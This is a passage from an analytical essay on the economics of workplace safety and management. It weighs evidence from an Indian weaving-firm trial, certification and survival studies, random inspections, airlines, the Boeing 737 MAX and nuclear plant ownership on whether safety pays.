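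The sample of 17 firms was too small for the usual statistical tests to be reliable, so the researchers calculated what the result would have been under each of the 12,376 ways of choosing 11 treatment firms from 17. The fall in defects was statistically significant by this test (p = 0.017), but the fall in yarn stocks was not. Defects fell and output rose at every treatment plant, so no single plant produced those results. The consultants also collected the data used to judge their own work, so to guard against bias the researchers visited about every two months and went through the figures with the owners.

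The trial's results are hard to generalise because the sample was small and the firms volunteered, belonged to a single industry and started with poor management. They averaged 2.60 on the survey's 1 to 5 scale, while American manufacturers averaged 3.33. A firm that already records its defects would not gain much from a consultant's advice to start recording them. The trial is therefore very good evidence that management can raise productivity, but weak evidence about how much a well-run firm would gain from further improvement.

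The trial also cannot show what safety contributed. One recommendation was to keep the factory floor tidy, partly to prevent accidents, and the researchers thought tidier floors meant fewer tools falling into machines and fewer fires. But they measured defects, stocks and output, not injuries. Even if they had counted injuries, the trial could have shown only that the whole package was profitable, because the consultants changed safety and the rest of management together.

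### Which practices lasted

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports on the researchers' return to the 17 firms in 2017. All of them agreed to take part again, though one was closing because its owner had died. The treatment plants were using 46 percent of the practices, down from 60 percent at the end of the first study, so they had lost about 40 percent of their gain. The control plants had fallen from 40 percent to 32 percent. The gap between the two groups that the researchers attributed to the trial was about 20 percentage points, much as it had been in 2011.

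The productivity gains seem to have lasted too. Treatment firms had 51 percent more looms per employee than they would have had without the trial, which suggests that each worker was spending less time on breakdowns. The researchers inferred from this that labour productivity was about 35 percent higher. They did not measure output again, so that figure assumes that looms per worker and output per worker were related as they were in a separate survey of 113 local firms.

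The practices that lasted were mostly those with quick and visible results. Ten or more plants had started to record defects by type, dispose of old stock or carry out preventive maintenance, and none had stopped. Plants were much more likely to abandon written procedures posted on the wall, daily efficiency charts and daily defect meetings. Safety programmes also rely on posted procedures and regular meetings. A meeting that prevents one serious accident in ten years has an even less visible benefit for a manager than one that reduces defects, so it may be among the first things a busy manager drops.

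Whether a practice lasted depended as much on people as on the type of practice. At the treatment plants, well over half of the lost practices were dropped because a new plant manager had arrived. Another common reason was that the directors had less time for the plant. This is relevant to Alcoa, whose safety programme depended heavily on its chief executive, O'Neill. Injuries there stayed low after he retired, but they might not have at a company with a less established programme.

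Other studies found different results on how long such gains last. Bloom and colleagues describe research by Giorcelli on Italian firms that sent managers to the United States for training under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. Compared with firms that applied but did not receive the training, these firms were 15 percent more productive after a year and 31 percent more after ten. But two studies of less intensive consulting at smaller firms found that the firms gradually abandoned the new practices within three years. Since few small firms can pay $250,000, a later trial in Colombia used local consultants at about $30,000 per firm.

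In the Indian trial, the control plants, which had made smaller changes, lost two-thirds of their gain, while the treatment plants lost 40 percent. This may be because management practices work best together. A weaving firm, for example, can't control its stock of yarn until it records what comes in and goes out. With so few plants, the difference could also be luck. If practices do depend on each other, a study that looks at them one at a time may find little effect from any of them, and a firm that copies just one may see little benefit.

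For safety, this would mean that whether it pays depends on the firm. The two equations in the previous section were based on the assumption that a unit of safety is worth the same to every firm. A plant that already records breakdowns and discusses them every morning can add near-misses to the agenda at almost no cost. A plant without such meetings would have to start them first and might lose money on the same safety programme.

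### Energy use and the case that good firms do both

The most direct evidence that well-run firms do several good things at once comes from research on energy use. In *Modern Management*, Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2010) matched over 300 British manufacturers in the management survey to official records of what their factories produced and spent. The main analysis covered the 272 with enough data. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management was associated with 17.4 percent lower energy intensity (energy spending as a share of output) and 3.7 percent higher productivity.

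Better-managed firms might have looked efficient only because they charged higher prices, which would increase the value of their output. The economists therefore repeated the analysis with energy as a share of costs and then, for a smaller group, with kilowatt-hours, and the link remained. The estimate is not very precise, since the standard error implies that the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 percent.

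The practices most closely linked to low energy use were reviewing performance figures, discussing them and acting when a target was missed. Tracking performance alone had no significant link to energy use. Scores for single practices are noisy, so the exact ranking may not mean much. It does fit O'Neill's rule at Alcoa that managers had to answer to him for each lost workday.

Bloom and colleagues say they haven't shown causation. A firm might hire consultants who both improve its management and cut its energy bill. The timing is also a problem, because the energy records run from 1999 to 2004 and the management interviews took place in 2006. Wright and colleagues criticized this kind of backward prediction. The timing would matter less if management changes slowly, as the Indian follow-up suggests it often does.

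This makes the common-cause explanation more plausible for safety, since managers who notice wasted heat and make someone responsible for it will probably also notice a missing guard rail. The energy savings can't explain much of the firms' success. Energy was only 1.7 percent of the value of output, so a 17.4 percent reduction saves about 0.3 percent of that value. Most of the advantage came from other things that good managers do, but someone who saw only that low-energy firms were more productive might conclude that saving energy was very lucrative.

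But a firm pays for all the energy it wastes, while some of the harm from poor safety falls on others. Good managers therefore have a reason to save energy even if they care nothing about the climate, and everyone else benefits from the lower emissions. They have a similar reason to prevent injuries that stop production, but not to prevent harm to outsiders. Firms score higher on the survey if they set demanding targets and meet them, and a firm that is good at meeting production targets might even take more risks with other people's safety. To test the link between management and safety properly, researchers would have to compare management scores with injuries and, separately, with harm to outsiders, since the results could differ.

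### Why firms leave profitable practices unused

The Indian trial is good evidence against the argument that firms would already have invested in safety if it were profitable. The changes made in the trial cost less than $3,000 per firm, excluding the consultants' fees, yet the firms had neglected them for decades.

Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant wasn't using each practice. Plants were not using about 15 percent of the practices because nobody there had heard of them, and slightly over 45 percent because the owners knew about them but thought they wouldn't pay. Many owners saw no need to record defects because their quality was as good as that of other local firms, which was true, but local standards were low. Many also preferred to run looms until they broke. The consultants usually changed these owners' minds by trying preventive maintenance on a few machines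 first.

Lack of money was not the obstacle, since the firms invested an average of $880,000 each during the two years of the trial, often in new machines or factories. The owners had less time to spare. They worked 68 hours a week on average, and some put off changes even after accepting that the changes would be profitable.

These explanations rely on the consultants' judgement that the owners were wrong, and some owners may have been right. By 2017, plants across the study had dropped about 4 percent of the practices because they had decided these weren't worthwhile. Bloom and Van Reenen also warn that a practice can raise productivity without raising profit, because introducing it takes money and effort. But the large fall in defects makes it hard to believe that the owners had been right about most of the practices.

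If owners can misjudge a practice that shows results within weeks, they can easily misjudge safety. A weaver who starts recording defects soon sees fewer of them, whereas efforts to prevent rare explosions may make no visible difference for twenty years and can't be tested convincingly on a few machines. Comparison with rivals is also a poor guide, because a firm in a dangerous industry can have an average safety record and still be missing cheap ways to prevent injuries. Some firms could probably earn more by spending more on safety but don't know it.

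A change that benefits a firm's owners may not benefit the employees who have to make it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes an experiment with football makers in Pakistan, where conflicting incentives inside firms held back a new technology. An incentive payment that was small for the firm significantly increased adoption. Bloom and colleagues describe a similar problem with energy improvements, which the maintenance department often pays for while the operations department gets the savings, so neither has a good reason to propose them. Safety can create the same conflict, since a supervisor with a production target loses output by stopping the line, while the savings on injury compensation appear in someone else's budget.

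Competition should eventually remove firms that waste money like this, but it can be very slow. A 50 percent tariff protected the Indian weavers from Chinese cloth. Well-run firms also found it hard to expand, because owners trusted only relatives with important decisions. A firm's size correlated much more strongly with the number of brothers and sons its leading director had (0.69) than with its management score (0.22). The average firm in the trial had been in business for 20 years without adopting most of the practices on the consultants' list. In a market like that, a firm could neglect profitable safety investments for just as long.

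## Workplace safety and company performance

Workplace injuries are a good test of whether firms neglect profitable safety measures, because injuries are common and employers pay part of the cost. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) cites an estimate of 9 million injuries and illnesses at American workplaces in 2007, which cost workers, firms and taxpayers about $250 billion, or roughly $28,000 per case. Researchers disagree about whether firms that prevent such cases earn more. One well-known study found that safety certification raised profits, while another found that safe firms were more likely to close.

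### How fewer injuries could raise or lower profit

An injury can cost a firm compensation payments, medical bills, fines and legal fees. Insurance covers much of this, so what a firm saves by preventing an injury depends on how its insurer sets premiums. If the insurer bases premiums on the firm's own injury record (experience rating), a safer firm eventually pays less. If not, most of the saving goes to the insurer and its other customers. McManus and Schaur also list costs that insurance doesn't cover, such as stopped production, damaged equipment, training for replacements and lower morale. Buhai, Cottini and Westergaard-Nielsen (2017), in *How Productive Is Workplace Health and Safety?*, add that satisfied employees are probably more productive and less likely to leave.

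Safety could also lower the wage bill, since people may accept less pay for a less dangerous job. Some economists believe that wages compensate workers fully for risk. If so, a firm already pays for all the danger it creates, which gives it a strong financial reason to reduce that danger. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, disputes this, arguing that workers often know little about the risks and have less bargaining power than their employers. In that case, wages compensate workers for only part of the risk, and the firm saves less by protecting them.

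The largest potential gain may come from process discipline. A factory that controls its operations closely enough to avoid accidents will probably also have fewer defects and late deliveries. High reliability theory predicts this, according to *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014). But in that case the profit comes from better control, and the fall in injuries is a by-product.

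Safety also has costs. Machines need guards, workers spend paid hours in training, and supervisors who are checking for hazards can't do other work. In McManus and Schaur's model, a manager has a fixed amount of time and can use it either to get more effort out of workers or to protect them. Slack on a production line, meaning spare time between steps, lets a worker deal with a jam properly but reduces the firm's output. Anthony Veltri, a safety researcher at Oregon State University, says in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business Will Fail* (2019) that as slack shrinks, productivity rises and so does the likelihood of accidents.

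### Multipliers for hidden costs

Safety consultants often tell managers that most of the cost of an accident is hidden. The figure they usually cite comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1931 book by H. W. Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers. He put the hidden costs, including the time of co-workers who stopped to help or look, at four times the cost of compensation and medical care. Heinrich acknowledged that the ratio would not hold at every plant, but people who quote it usually leave that out. Later safety researchers could not find his case files, so nobody can check the calculation.

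The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) offers an online calculator that uses multipliers from a 1981 Stanford study of the construction industry. It sets the hidden costs of a claim at 4.5 times the direct cost for claims under $3,000, but only 1.1 times for claims of $10,000 or more. This makes sense because any injury that stops work takes up some of a supervisor's time, but that time doesn't rise in proportion to the direct cost.

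For a firm with ten claims of $1,000 and one of $90,000, Heinrich's ratio gives hidden costs of $400,000, while OSHA's multipliers give $144,000. Most of a typical compensation bill comes from a few expensive claims, so a ratio close to one is the better guess for the whole bill. McManus and Schaur likewise describe the indirect costs as "equally substantial".

Much higher ratios are also in circulation. In 1993 the British Health and Safety Executive published case studies in which uninsured losses were 8 to 36 times the cost of insurance. Those losses included spoiled products and broken equipment from incidents that hurt nobody, so the ratios are useful to firms with such losses but don't measure the hidden cost of an injury.

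Even an accurate multiplier would not show that safety pays, because it compares one cost of an injury with another and leaves out the cost of prevention. Some hidden costs also don't fall when injuries do. For example, a firm with a full-time claims manager pays the same salary whether it has 30 claims or 25.

### Firms with a safety certificate

OHSAS 18001, introduced in 1999, was an international standard for managing workplace safety. To be certified, a firm had to identify hazards, assess the risks, set up controls, measure whether they worked, and then have an independent auditor check the system. Lo and colleagues searched 8,477 listed American manufacturers and found 374 that had been certified by 2011. They analysed the 211 with a known certification date and adequate financial records.

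The study compared each certified firm with an average of 28 others in the same industry that were between half and twice its size and had almost the same performance two years before it was certified. Over the next four years, the certified firms' return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the firm owns) rose by a median of 1.41 percentage points more than the comparison firms'. Sales growth and operating income per employee also improved. About 59 percent of the certified firms did better than their comparison group on return on assets.

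Lo and colleagues were more confident than their data justify when they concluded that certification "unequivocally" improved both safety and financial results. Firms choose whether and when to apply, and a firm may well apply when a new chief executive is reorganising everything else. The timing also weakens the case that certification raised profits. Preparing for certification takes 6 to 18 months, but profits began to pull ahead between the second and first years before certification, when some firms can hardly have started on the safety work.

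Matching on a single year's profit can also create a false gain. Suppose well-managed firms usually earn 8 percent on their assets and others usually earn 5. The only ordinary firms that match a well-managed one are those having an unusually good year. When their profits fall back to 5 percent, the well-managed firm appears to have gained 3 percentage points relative to them. Lo and colleagues partly address this problem. If the comparison firms had been having a lucky year, their profits should have jumped just before the match, but the groups did not differ significantly in that year.

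Most of the extra profit must have come from something other than fewer injuries. For a firm with $1 billion in assets, 1.41 points is about $14 million a year. Suppose the firm has 4,000 workers and 4.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 of them each year, the 2012 rate for American manufacturing that McManus and Schaur report. If certification prevented a fifth of these, there would be 37 fewer cases. At $28,000 each, that would save the firm, its workers and taxpayers about $1 million in total. Multiplying that by five, as Heinrich would have done, still gives only about $5 million. Some of the extra profit may have come from new customers, since companies such as Apple were asking suppliers for certificates, and sales growth picked up in the year after certification. The rest could have come from better process control or simply better management.

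It is fairly clear that certified workplaces have fewer injuries. Lo and colleagues measured safety by violations of OSHA rules, which depend partly on how often inspectors visit, and had trouble separating selection from improvement after certification. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, separated the two using injury records for individual workplaces. Workplaces that applied for certificates already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by a further 20 percent relative to similar workplaces. Because the researchers compared changes over time, other changes made around the time of certification, such as hiring a new manager, could still explain part of the fall.

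A buyer who wants a safe supplier can therefore treat the certificate as useful information, whether or not the standard caused the good record. But a firm deciding whether to apply needs to know how much of that record the standard caused, because it would get only that part of the benefit.

### The Oregon survival study

The best-known evidence against the claim that safety pays is *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020). The researchers followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those providing a safe workplace were less likely to survive. Co-author John Gray said most of the team had expected the opposite (Fisher College of Business, *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*).

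An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. The researchers measured safety using "disabling claims", in which a worker missed at least three days of work or was likely to be permanently disabled, and also considered the cost of those claims. Serious injuries are harder for firms to hide than minor ones, so limiting the study to them was a sensible way to reduce underreporting.

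Organisations with claims survived up to 56 percent longer than those without. In its press release, University College Dublin (2020) said that firms with safe workplaces were 20 percent more likely to close. The pattern was strongest among larger and older companies. Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims costs were more likely to harm young or fast-growing firms.

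One objection is that firms that survive longer have more time to record a claim, which could by itself produce a large difference in survival between firms with and without claims. Suppose that every firm has a 10 percent chance of closing each year and a separate 10 percent chance of recording a claim, and that claims have no effect on closure. The average firm lasts ten years. But firms that never record a claim last 5.3 years on average, while those that record at least one last 14.3 years, so injuries would seem to almost triple a firm's life.

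Researchers can solve this problem by updating each firm's record as time passes. At any date, they can take the firms still open, compare those that have had a claim with those that have not, and see which close next. In the example, 10 percent of each group would close in the following year, and the false effect would disappear. Pagell and colleagues cite standard guides to handling variables that change over time and firms that were already open when the records began. They also report claims costs by quarter. They therefore seem to have dealt with this problem, and it would be unfair to dismiss the study because of it.

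Claims also reflect how much work a firm is doing, and updating the records doesn't correct for this. Suppose one worker in 100 has a disabling injury each year at every firm. A firm with 20 workers then has an 82 percent chance of getting through the year without a claim, and a firm with 200 has a 13 percent chance. The small firm will usually look safer even though its workers face the same risk, and small firms also close more often. The researchers compared firms of similar size and controlled for growth, staff turnover, output per worker, industry and date, though they had only rough substitutes for some of these. Broad size groups would leave part of the problem in place, because a group for firms with "more than 100" employees would include both a company with 101 and one with 5,000.

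One of the study's results suggests that something like this happened. Among companies with more than 100 employees, higher claims were associated with better survival, up to just over $9 million a quarter. For a company with 150 employees, that would be $60,000 per employee each quarter. Savings on guard rails could not plausibly offset injuries on that scale. It is much more likely that the companies with the largest claims survived because they were very large or very busy.

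A failing firm may also look safe because it is failing. As orders fall, it runs fewer shifts and lays people off, so fewer workers get hurt. Those who remain may be afraid to report injuries. McManus and Schaur cite research showing that workers hide injuries or work through them when they fear losing their jobs. In either case, a low number of injury claims would predict closure without having caused it.

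Pagell and colleagues could not determine why firms with claims lasted longer, as Rosbach acknowledges in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*. She and Fisher College nevertheless write that the data refute the idea that safety generally improves profits. This goes too far, since the study measured survival instead of profit and did not have random variation in safety. It does show that any commercial benefit of safety is not large and widespread enough to be visible in the survival of ordinary firms. The safe firms in Oregon were not doing noticeably better, as they should have been if preventing injuries were as profitable as the multipliers imply.

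### Productivity in Denmark and in coal mines

Productivity shows how safety affects a firm's operations more directly than survival does. Buhai and colleagues linked Danish records of firms and their employees to a survey of working conditions. Better conditions in two areas, "internal climate" and "monotonous repetitive work", were associated with substantially higher productivity. They used methods meant to account for hidden differences between firms, including some that change over time. But the survey recorded conditions only once, so they could not track how a firm's productivity changed as its conditions improved. Improving air or reducing repetitive work is also quite different from installing machine guards, because it affects everyone on every shift, while a guard makes a difference only when someone slips.

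In coal mining, stricter safety enforcement seems to have cost more than it saved. In 2006, the United States created a category of "flagrant" violation, with penalties of up to $220,000. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (Li 2020) found that after a mine was cited for a flagrant violation, injuries fell by 20 percent and output per miner fell by 6 percent. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

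That ratio is close enough to one that the conclusion depends heavily on the value given to an injury. If each injury cost 30 percent more than the estimate, the two sides would balance. Inspectors also don't choose mines at random. A mine is more likely to get a flagrant violation just after a terrible year, and its injuries would probably fall somewhat the next year anyway. That would make enforcement look more effective than it was and understate the cost per injury prevented. Li's result is still one of the few that estimate both sides of the trade-off in money.

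### Randomly assigned inspections in California

California's safety agency randomly chooses some of the workplaces it inspects. This avoids a problem in most research on inspections, which is that inspectors usually go where there have been accidents or complaints. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

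Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs. These figures imply that the average injury cost about a fifth less, so inspections may have prevented severe injuries in particular. The cost figure is probably less reliable, because a few very expensive claims can change it substantially.

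The researchers found no discernible effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or survival. This is good evidence against the fear that safety inspections ruin businesses. But people sometimes cite the study as proof that safety is profitable, which is a different claim.

The study detected neither a loss nor a gain, but it could have missed either. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the uninspected firms closed. With 409 firms in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so the study could not have distinguished a closure rate of 10 percent among the inspected firms from one of 7 or 13 percent. Sales and credit ratings are even less informative about the cost of a few machine guards, which would be tiny compared with the normal fluctuations in a firm's business.

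Levine said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but an inspected firm also has to fix whatever the inspector finds and may pay a fine. Its gain is the saving on compensation minus those costs.

Whether a gain is possible depends on what the firm was doing before. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) contrast two models. In the traditional one, the firm has already chosen the most profitable level of safety, so an inspection can only push it away from that level. In the behavioural one, managers attend to one problem at a time and have neglected safety until an inspection draws their attention to it. The owners of the Indian weaving firms, who for decades had overlooked cheap ways to reduce defects, fit the behavioural model well. Mendeloff and Gray's earlier research on penalties also fits it to some extent. Inspections that led to fines prevented injuries at smaller workplaces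 but not at those with more than 250 workers, which are more likely to employ someone who works full-time on safety.

The California results are compatible with both models, because a small step away from the most profitable level of safety costs very little. At that level, the last dollar spent on safety earns back exactly one dollar. The next dollar might earn back 98 cents and the one after that 96. A firm could therefore reduce injuries by 9 percent and lose almost nothing, but reducing them by 90 percent might lose it a great deal. The experiment shows that a modest improvement is affordable, but not how much further a firm could go before the losses became serious.

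The experiment also can't directly contradict the Oregon study. Pagell and colleagues compared firms that had claims with firms that had none, whereas the inspections prevented about one injury in eleven. Even if injuries did help firms survive, the effect of so small a reduction on survival would have been nearly impossible to detect among 818 workplaces.

### When money determines safety

The evidence that a firm's finances affect its safety is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates at American firms rose when the firms had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when they received extra cash. They used several methods to separate the effect of money from other differences between firms. They also found that firms with more injuries had a lower market value, but poor management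 could explain both.

McManus and Schaur studied a different kind of financial pressure, the growth of Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007. Imports grew faster in some industries than in others, mostly for reasons unrelated to how carefully American plants were run. To make sure of this, the economists used two measures of import competition, one based on a change in US tariff policy in 2001.

In the average industry, Chinese imports grew by 128 percent over five years. This increased the growth of injury rates by about 13 percentage points at the smallest tenth of plants and by about 10 points at the median plant. It had no significant effect at the largest plants. McManus and Schaur estimate that import growth caused between 62,000 and 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, or about 7 percent of all cases in manufacturing.

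Their explanation is that much of the cost of an injury comes later, and a firm that closes never pays it. Suppose an injury will raise a firm's insurance premiums by $10,000 in each of the next three years. If the firm has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, it can expect to pay about $27,000. If the chance is 40 percent, it can expect to pay less than $12,000. The injury hurts the worker just as much, but the struggling firm has less than half the financial incentive to prevent it. Such a firm is partly judgment-proof, meaning it won't be able to pay for all the harm it causes. Cutting corners on safety may even raise output and so keep the firm open longer.

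Pressure from investors can have a similar effect at firms in no danger of closing. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found more injuries at companies whose managers were struggling to meet earnings forecasts, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?*. Ozel told ISHN that the companies were cutting spending and asking employees to work harder, for example through overtime. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, where workers are presumably better able to refuse.

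These findings push the correlation between safety and profit in opposite directions. Firms with plenty of cash buy more safety, which makes safe firms look profitable. But a firm that pushes its workers hard to meet a forecast reports higher earnings and more injuries in the same year, which makes safety look expensive. A study's answer will depend partly on whether it compares rich firms with poor ones or good quarters with bad ones. (Researchers have asked similar questions about airlines, whose finances may affect their accident rates.)

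They also help explain why the Oregon results differed by size. If small firms in trouble cut back on safety, their injuries should predict closure, and high claims costs were in fact more likely to harm the survival of small and young firms. Large firms rarely face that danger. Their claims may mostly reflect how many people they employ and how busy they are, both of which are associated with survival.

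### How large the effect on profit is likely to be

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary safety improvements have only a small effect on profit, whether positive or negative. An American employer pays around $700 per worker a year for compensation insurance. If a firm saved 26 percent of that, as in California, it would gain about $180 per worker. Avoiding hidden costs of the same size would raise the gain to $360. One extra hour of safety training a month, at a labour cost of $30 an hour, would also cost $360 per worker a year.

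A firm that achieves the same reduction by moving a walkway or fixing a known hazard keeps most of the money. This is probably why case studies of successful programmes and complaints about burdensome rules can both be accurate. At plants where managers have neglected safety, the first improvements are cheap and may well pay for themselves. In the coal mines, where regulators pushed much harder, the losses seem to have exceeded the savings. None of these studies randomly varied safety spending and measured the resulting profit, so none shows that an already careful firm would recover an additional dollar spent on safety.

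Avoiding an injury is worth much more to the worker than to the firm. McManus and Schaur report that estimates of this value to workers generally range from 75 to 200 percent of yearly income, or $37,500 to $100,000 for someone earning $50,000. Pagell and his co-authors attribute the Oregon results to this gap, since individual workers and society bear most of the cost of poor safety.

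## Rare, severe accidents: airlines, nuclear plants and banks

An airline that neglects maintenance may go decades without a crash, whereas a factory that neglects its machine guards will usually have more injuries within a year or two. Tail risk, the chance of a rare and very large loss, is therefore a harder test of whether safety pays. A firm can ignore it and look more profitable than its careful rivals until such a loss occurs.

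Suppose a careless firm has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. A disaster costs either firm $500 million, and being careful costs $2 million a year (the numbers are invented). Care is a good investment because it avoids an average loss of $2.5 million a year. But about 90 percent of careless firms will get through ten years without a disaster, saving $20 million each. A chief executive who runs a careless firm for five years has a 95 percent chance of leaving before a disaster happens.

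A clean record is also very weak evidence that a firm is careful. Over 20 years, 82 percent of careless firms and 90 percent of careful ones have no disaster. If an insurer initially put the chance that a firm was careless at 50 percent, 20 years without a disaster would lower that estimate only to 47 percent.

Researchers can calculate how much data they would need to tell the two groups apart. If p and q are the yearly risks, the usual formula for the number of firm-years in each group (one firm observed for one year) is

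n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With risks of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, n is about 4,700. In an industry with 50 careful firms and 50 careless ones, collecting that much data would take more than 90 years. Injuries are far easier to study. If careless factories have 20 injuries a year and careful ones have 10, the equivalent formula for counts shows that a study needs only three factories of each kind for one year.

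Researchers therefore study more common events, such as minor accidents, small fires or bad days on the stock market, and hope that whatever prevents these also prevents disasters.

### Airline profits and accidents

Even large airlines have few fatal accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, and the average airline had a fatal accident about once every six years. Rose therefore counted non-fatal accidents too, which raised the average to 1.3 accidents a year. She compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin.

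An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate fell just short of statistical significance. When Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, the effect was larger and more precise. She took this as strong evidence against the idea that some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety, though it counts only against permanent differences in management.

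Rose's result also concerns how an airline's finances affect its safety, rather than whether safety raises profit. It fits the evidence that ordinary firms have more injuries when they are short of cash. The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines and was unclear at the six largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may borrow more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may watch them more closely.

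Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, but at large airlines higher profits went with more reported incidents. The more profitable large airlines may not have been more dangerous, because incident counts depend on what staff choose to report, and Rose notes that a safety-conscious airline may report more.

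*Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, by the economist Savage, reviews two later studies that disagree about small airlines. Raghavan and Rhoades found much the same pattern as Rose among 30 American airlines between 1980 and 2002. Dionne and others studied 120 Canadian airlines and found that smaller ones with higher margins had more accidents. But small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and those whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records. Neither study found a significant link between margins and accidents at large airlines.

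Another study, by Madsen, may explain some of the disagreement. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Trimming a few costs can be enough for an airline just short of its target, but not for one far below it. If accidents peak near the target, a study that fits a straight line could find that profit makes airlines safer or more dangerous, depending on which airlines it includes.

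### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

Savage points out that airlines usually don't even allude to their safety records in advertisements. If safety paid by attracting customers, they would presumably compete on it, especially since, in economic theory, firms can avoid a price war by offering different levels of quality.

Savage's main explanation is that passengers can't observe the risk. They can compare fares and legroom, but crashes are so rare that most large American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records. An airline that spent more on pilot training could not prove that it was safer, so it could not charge more. Passengers can recognise very large differences, however. Savage cites research by Barnett, who put the risk of death at 1 in 14 million flights for airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000 for those from the poorest group. On routes where airlines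 from both groups compete, safety may well affect which one people choose.

Mentioning safety can also remind people of danger. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the historian Richard Popp on airline advertising. By the 1930s, airlines followed unwritten rules to keep mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Pan Am broke these rules in the 1980s by advertising its security, and in 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The bombing would have hurt Pan Am whatever it had advertised, so this is weak evidence that the campaign was a mistake.

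Airlines lose passengers after a crash, but not for long. A study of American crashes from 1960 to 1985, which Savage cites, found that the airline lost 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand, or about 1 percent of a year's. In Taiwan, the airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly demand for two and a half months, or about 5 percent of a year's.

An airline that becomes careless can therefore keep charging the normal fare and may earn extra profit for several years before its crash rate visibly rises. Savage thinks passengers can at least recognise a "notorious" airline and avoid it. That gives airlines a reason to avoid being conspicuously less safe than their rivals, but little reason to be safer.

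### What the 737 MAX cost Boeing

An aircraft manufacturer has more to lose than an airline, because a design fault affects every aircraft of that model. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new model from Airbus. It added software that could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. Part of the aircraft's appeal was that pilots of older 737s would need little retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

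Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing did very well between the launch and the second crash, earning a record $10.5 billion in 2018. Its share price peaked on 1 March 2019, four months after the first crash and nine days before the second.

Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, with $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines and the rest in extra production costs. A 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice added about $700 million beyond what Boeing was already paying airlines. A 2025 agreement added $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending, bringing the total to roughly $20 billion. A judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing that November, seven years after the first crash.

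This total leaves out cancelled orders and most payments to victims' families. Boeing's net losses from 2019 to 2024 came to about $36 billion, but the pandemic, a strike and unprofitable defence contracts caused much of that.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million when it assesses regulations, which puts the 346 deaths at $4.5 billion. Boeing itself lost more than four times as much, so external harm was not the main problem. If Boeing had seen even a 5 percent chance of a $20 billion loss, it should have been willing to spend $1 billion to remove that chance. A second sensor and better training would have been a bargain for its shareholders, but for years nobody could have seen this from its accounts.

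Boeing did not fix its habits even after a loss of this size. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production of the aircraft, which hurt Boeing's revenue again.

### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s, many American states stopped regulating the price at which power plants sold electricity. Utilities handed about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices, some of which bought the plants. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to make money quickly.

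She compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. State electricity laws largely determined which reactors changed hands and when, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. Before the transfers, the two groups had similar safety records and trends.

Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), her doctoral thesis, contains an earlier version of the study with these estimates.

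| Measure of safety | Change after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% |

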